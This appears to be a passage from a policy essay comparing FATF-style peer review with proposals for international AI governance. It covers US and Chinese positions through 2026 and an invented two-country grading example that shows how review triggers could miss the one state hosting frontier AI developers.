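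Other proposals rely on gentler pressure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Heim and colleagues suggested FATF-style peer review of how governments oversee computing power. This would help governments share information and align their rules without a treaty. If it also copied the FATF's lists, they would put pressure on a country only if others acted on them. Banks avoid listed countries partly because their own regulators expect it, and they have plenty of other customers, but a hospital that runs on an American AI model may have no good substitute if the United States is listed.

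*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Member states could let it monitor their data centres remotely and cryptographically, and might later admit its auditors. That would produce better evidence than a review of documents, but the agency would have little power to punish violations. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that individual governments, not the IAEA, apply nuclear export controls, and that an AI agency would likewise depend on governments.

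*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies dominance by technologically advanced countries as a problem in itself, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure as a model of clear rules and transparent process. A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so the losing state cannot block it alone. But the usual remedy is to let the injured country raise tariffs against the offender, which a small economy can seldom do without hurting itself more than the offender. In 2019 the United States also halted WTO appeals by blocking the appointment of new judges.

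### What Washington and Beijing have said

The American government has rejected most of these ideas outright. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes how the government spoke against UN-led governance at a Security Council debate that September, the day before the UN launched an annual dialogue on AI. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

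The US refusal leaves some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration had not yet decided.

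US domestic policy is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and states explicitly that it does not create mandatory licensing. The United States would not currently meet the licensing rules that Trager and colleagues outline.

China is much more supportive of international bodies, or at least of one it is creating itself. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Chinese officials plan to base it in Shanghai and describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with no suggestion that members would assess one another.

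In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his remarks, also notes that President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails.

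Much of this is still vague. Shortly before the meeting, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work.

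Exchanging test methods is the closest the two governments have come to mutual review, and it could lead to more. But a review with only these two members would have a different problem from the FATF's. Terman and Voeten found that governments are harsher on political opponents, and Washington and Beijing would have strong reason to mark each other down. Each would also suspect the other of requesting test results to steal secrets.

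### Where the comparison with finance fails

The FATF can rely on banks because they stand between criminals and the financial system, so a government can order them to check customers and then inspect whether they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a company can train a model on its own machines without an intermediary. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of them also develop models, so asking the owners of the computers to report suspicious customers would often mean asking them to report themselves.

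The FATF's leading members also broadly agreed on the goal of stopping criminals and terrorists from moving money. Trager and colleagues see a similar shared interest among the great powers in nuclear energy and aviation, but much less in AI, where each leading state would like to know what its rival's companies can do.

AI assessors would also lack an agreed standard like the one the FATF's assessors use. For example, there is not yet an agreed definition of an adequate safety test. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the UN dialogue produce a framework for evaluating frontier models, but the UN's scientific panel declined to recommend policies for fear of politicising its evidence. Until governments agree on a standard, assessors will have wide discretion, and so plenty of room for favouritism.

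AI also changes too fast for the FATF's timetable. The UN panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. A mutual evaluation takes up to 18 months, so task length could double two to four times between the start of a review and the published report.

The comparison is stronger for the use of AI than for its development. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating one, so a stolen or freely published model could run in many countries, including small ones with lax rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is about governing models in use, identifies anti-money-laundering rules as the closest analogue. It notes that those rules withstand cross-border evasion only because governments built bodies such as the FATF to coordinate them. A review covering many states would make sense for this problem, alongside a deeper review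 of the few states that host frontier developers.

### An invented review with ten outcomes

Suppose a new AI body grades countries on ten outcomes, using the FATF's four grades. Nine of the outcomes cover areas like data protection, incident reporting, consumer complaints and the use of AI in public services. The tenth is frontier model safety, meaning that developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail.

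Magna, the invented great power, hosts the world's leading AI developers and has excellent regulators for almost everything. But Magna lets developers release a model without testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and some do. Parva hosts no frontier developers, but its hospitals and banks use Magna's models. Its two AI regulators also handle broadcasting licences.

| | Magna | Parva |
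|---|---|---|
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 9 | 1 |
| Outcomes rated moderate | 0 | 6 |
| Outcomes rated low | 1 (frontier model safety) | 2 |
| Outcomes not applicable | 0 | 1 (frontier model safety) |
| Breadth test: 8 or more low or moderate, at least 2 of them low | Not referred | Referred |
| Single-grave-failure test: low on frontier model safety | Referred | Not referred |

The breadth test resembles the FATF's and produces the same kind of result. Under it, Parva goes to the committee that can recommend sanctions, but Magna, the only one of the two that could release a dangerous new model, does not. The argument that a country's strengths make up for a single gap is much weaker in AI than in finance. Magna's good procedure for consumer complaints doesn't make an untested model safer, and once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no regulator can get it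 back.

The single-failure test catches Magna, but like the rule that FATF members blocked, it gives the government a strong reason to press for a better grade. The body could make that pressure harder to apply by tying the test to a fact instead of a grade. For example, the test could be whether any developer had released a model above a certain size without an outside safety test.

Even after a referral, a few friendly states could block sanctions against Magna under a consensus rule. Magna will easily find such states in a world that depends on its AI models.

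### Design choices and reasons the leaders might refuse

Magna's case strongly supports fixing the triggers in advance. If members decide case by case which failures deserve attention, they will least want to start with the most powerful member. But fixed triggers can also protect members if members write them with the likely results in mind, as some FATF members did when they blocked the single-grade rule. An AI body would therefore do better to settle its triggers before it grades anyone.

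*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts countries into tiers, already publishes the conditions for each tier. Some are easy to meet without making any model safer, such as having hosted an AI conference since 2024, so the choice of conditions matters as much as setting them early. The leading states might still refuse to sign, because there are only two of them and each can tell before the grades come out who would do badly on a test of frontier safety.

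Scaling obligations to capability would put most of the burden on the United States and China without naming them. Licensing thresholds like those of Trager and colleagues work this way, though they would need updating as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. The two countries could object that they would bear nearly all the burden while countries with no frontier developers helped write the rules.

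A review body could reserve board seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does. That might persuade them to join, but the seats would also protect them when they are reviewed. A reasonable compromise would be to let them help write the standard but keep them out of decisions on individual reviews.

Independent assessors would help reduce both favouritism and hostility, and the people Carraro questioned about UN human rights reviews thought experts more accurate than governments. For AI, the body could appoint experts for fixed terms and forbid the plenary to change their grades. The leading states would have a serious objection about secrets. Trager and colleagues warn that inspectors with close access to the most advanced companies would probably spread dangerous techniques, which is why their plan leaves those companies to their home governments. Under that plan, the assessors would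 judge a regulator largely on evidence it had chosen to show them. One possible solution is to let a few vetted assessors read the full test results on government premises and take nothing away, but a government that distrusts international bodies may not accept even that.

Publishing findings is the easiest of these choices to defend because it requires few resources and lets outsiders compare how the body treats different states. A leading state could fairly object that a detailed account of a failed safety test would help attackers and competitors. The body could therefore publish the grade, the reasons for it and the deadline for improvement, and keep the technical details confidential. Publication should be automatic after a set period so that a government can't suppress a bad report. If a state refused to take part, outsiders could still rate it from public documents, much as *Frontier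 AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses membership lists and joint statements. Such documents show which laws and agreements exist, but not what a developer found when it tested its model.

The hardest choice is whether to adopt sanctions that the reviewed state cannot veto. This would require both taking away the state's vote and having sanctions take effect unless members agree to stop them. Russia's case in the FATF suggests that taking away the vote alone would not be enough. A leading state could respond by leaving or never joining, and the American boycott of the UN human rights review suggests that this threat is credible. The countries that depend on American models would also lose more from a trade war over AI than the United States would.

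Smaller penalties may therefore work better than large ones. A government could stop buying an uncertified country's models for its own public services, or require its own safety tests before companies could sell them. Neither step would require the reviewed state's consent or action by other members. The developer could fix the problem by passing the tests, whatever its home government thought of the review. A large market such as the European Union could probably impose such conditions, but Parva could not do so alone because a developer might stop serving it.

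### Whether an unequal review is worth having

Some would say a review with no power over the leading states is not worth setting up, because it would be strict only about the small share of AI computing power in other countries. It might even do harm by making a dangerous gap look acceptable. Magna's government could advertise nine good grades out of ten to potential buyers of its models, much as the Treasury presented the FATF's 2026 evaluation as a success.

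Frank findings may still matter without any penalty. They seem to have done so in the United States, where Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act four years after the FATF gave the country a low grade on company ownership. Insurers, investors, the developers' own staff and foreign governments deciding which models to buy would also read an AI report. They cannot judge a developer's safety tests from the outside, so even an unenforceable report would tell them something they could not otherwise learn.

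The American example also shows that published findings can't be the main protection against a dangerous model, because the reforms they prompt come too slowly and are too easy to reverse. Congress took four years to act, and a later administration exempted domestic companies. At the rate the UN panel reported, the length of task that AI agents can handle would double seven to twelve times in four years.

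Peer reviews of the leading AI states are still worth having, provided that good grades in other areas do not hide the most important one, the grade on frontier safety. Independent experts could publish a separate report on frontier safety, with no overall score, for each state that hosts a frontier developer. The United States and China might not cooperate at first. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could start a scheme and expand it later. That group could begin by testing the American and Chinese models sold in its own markets.
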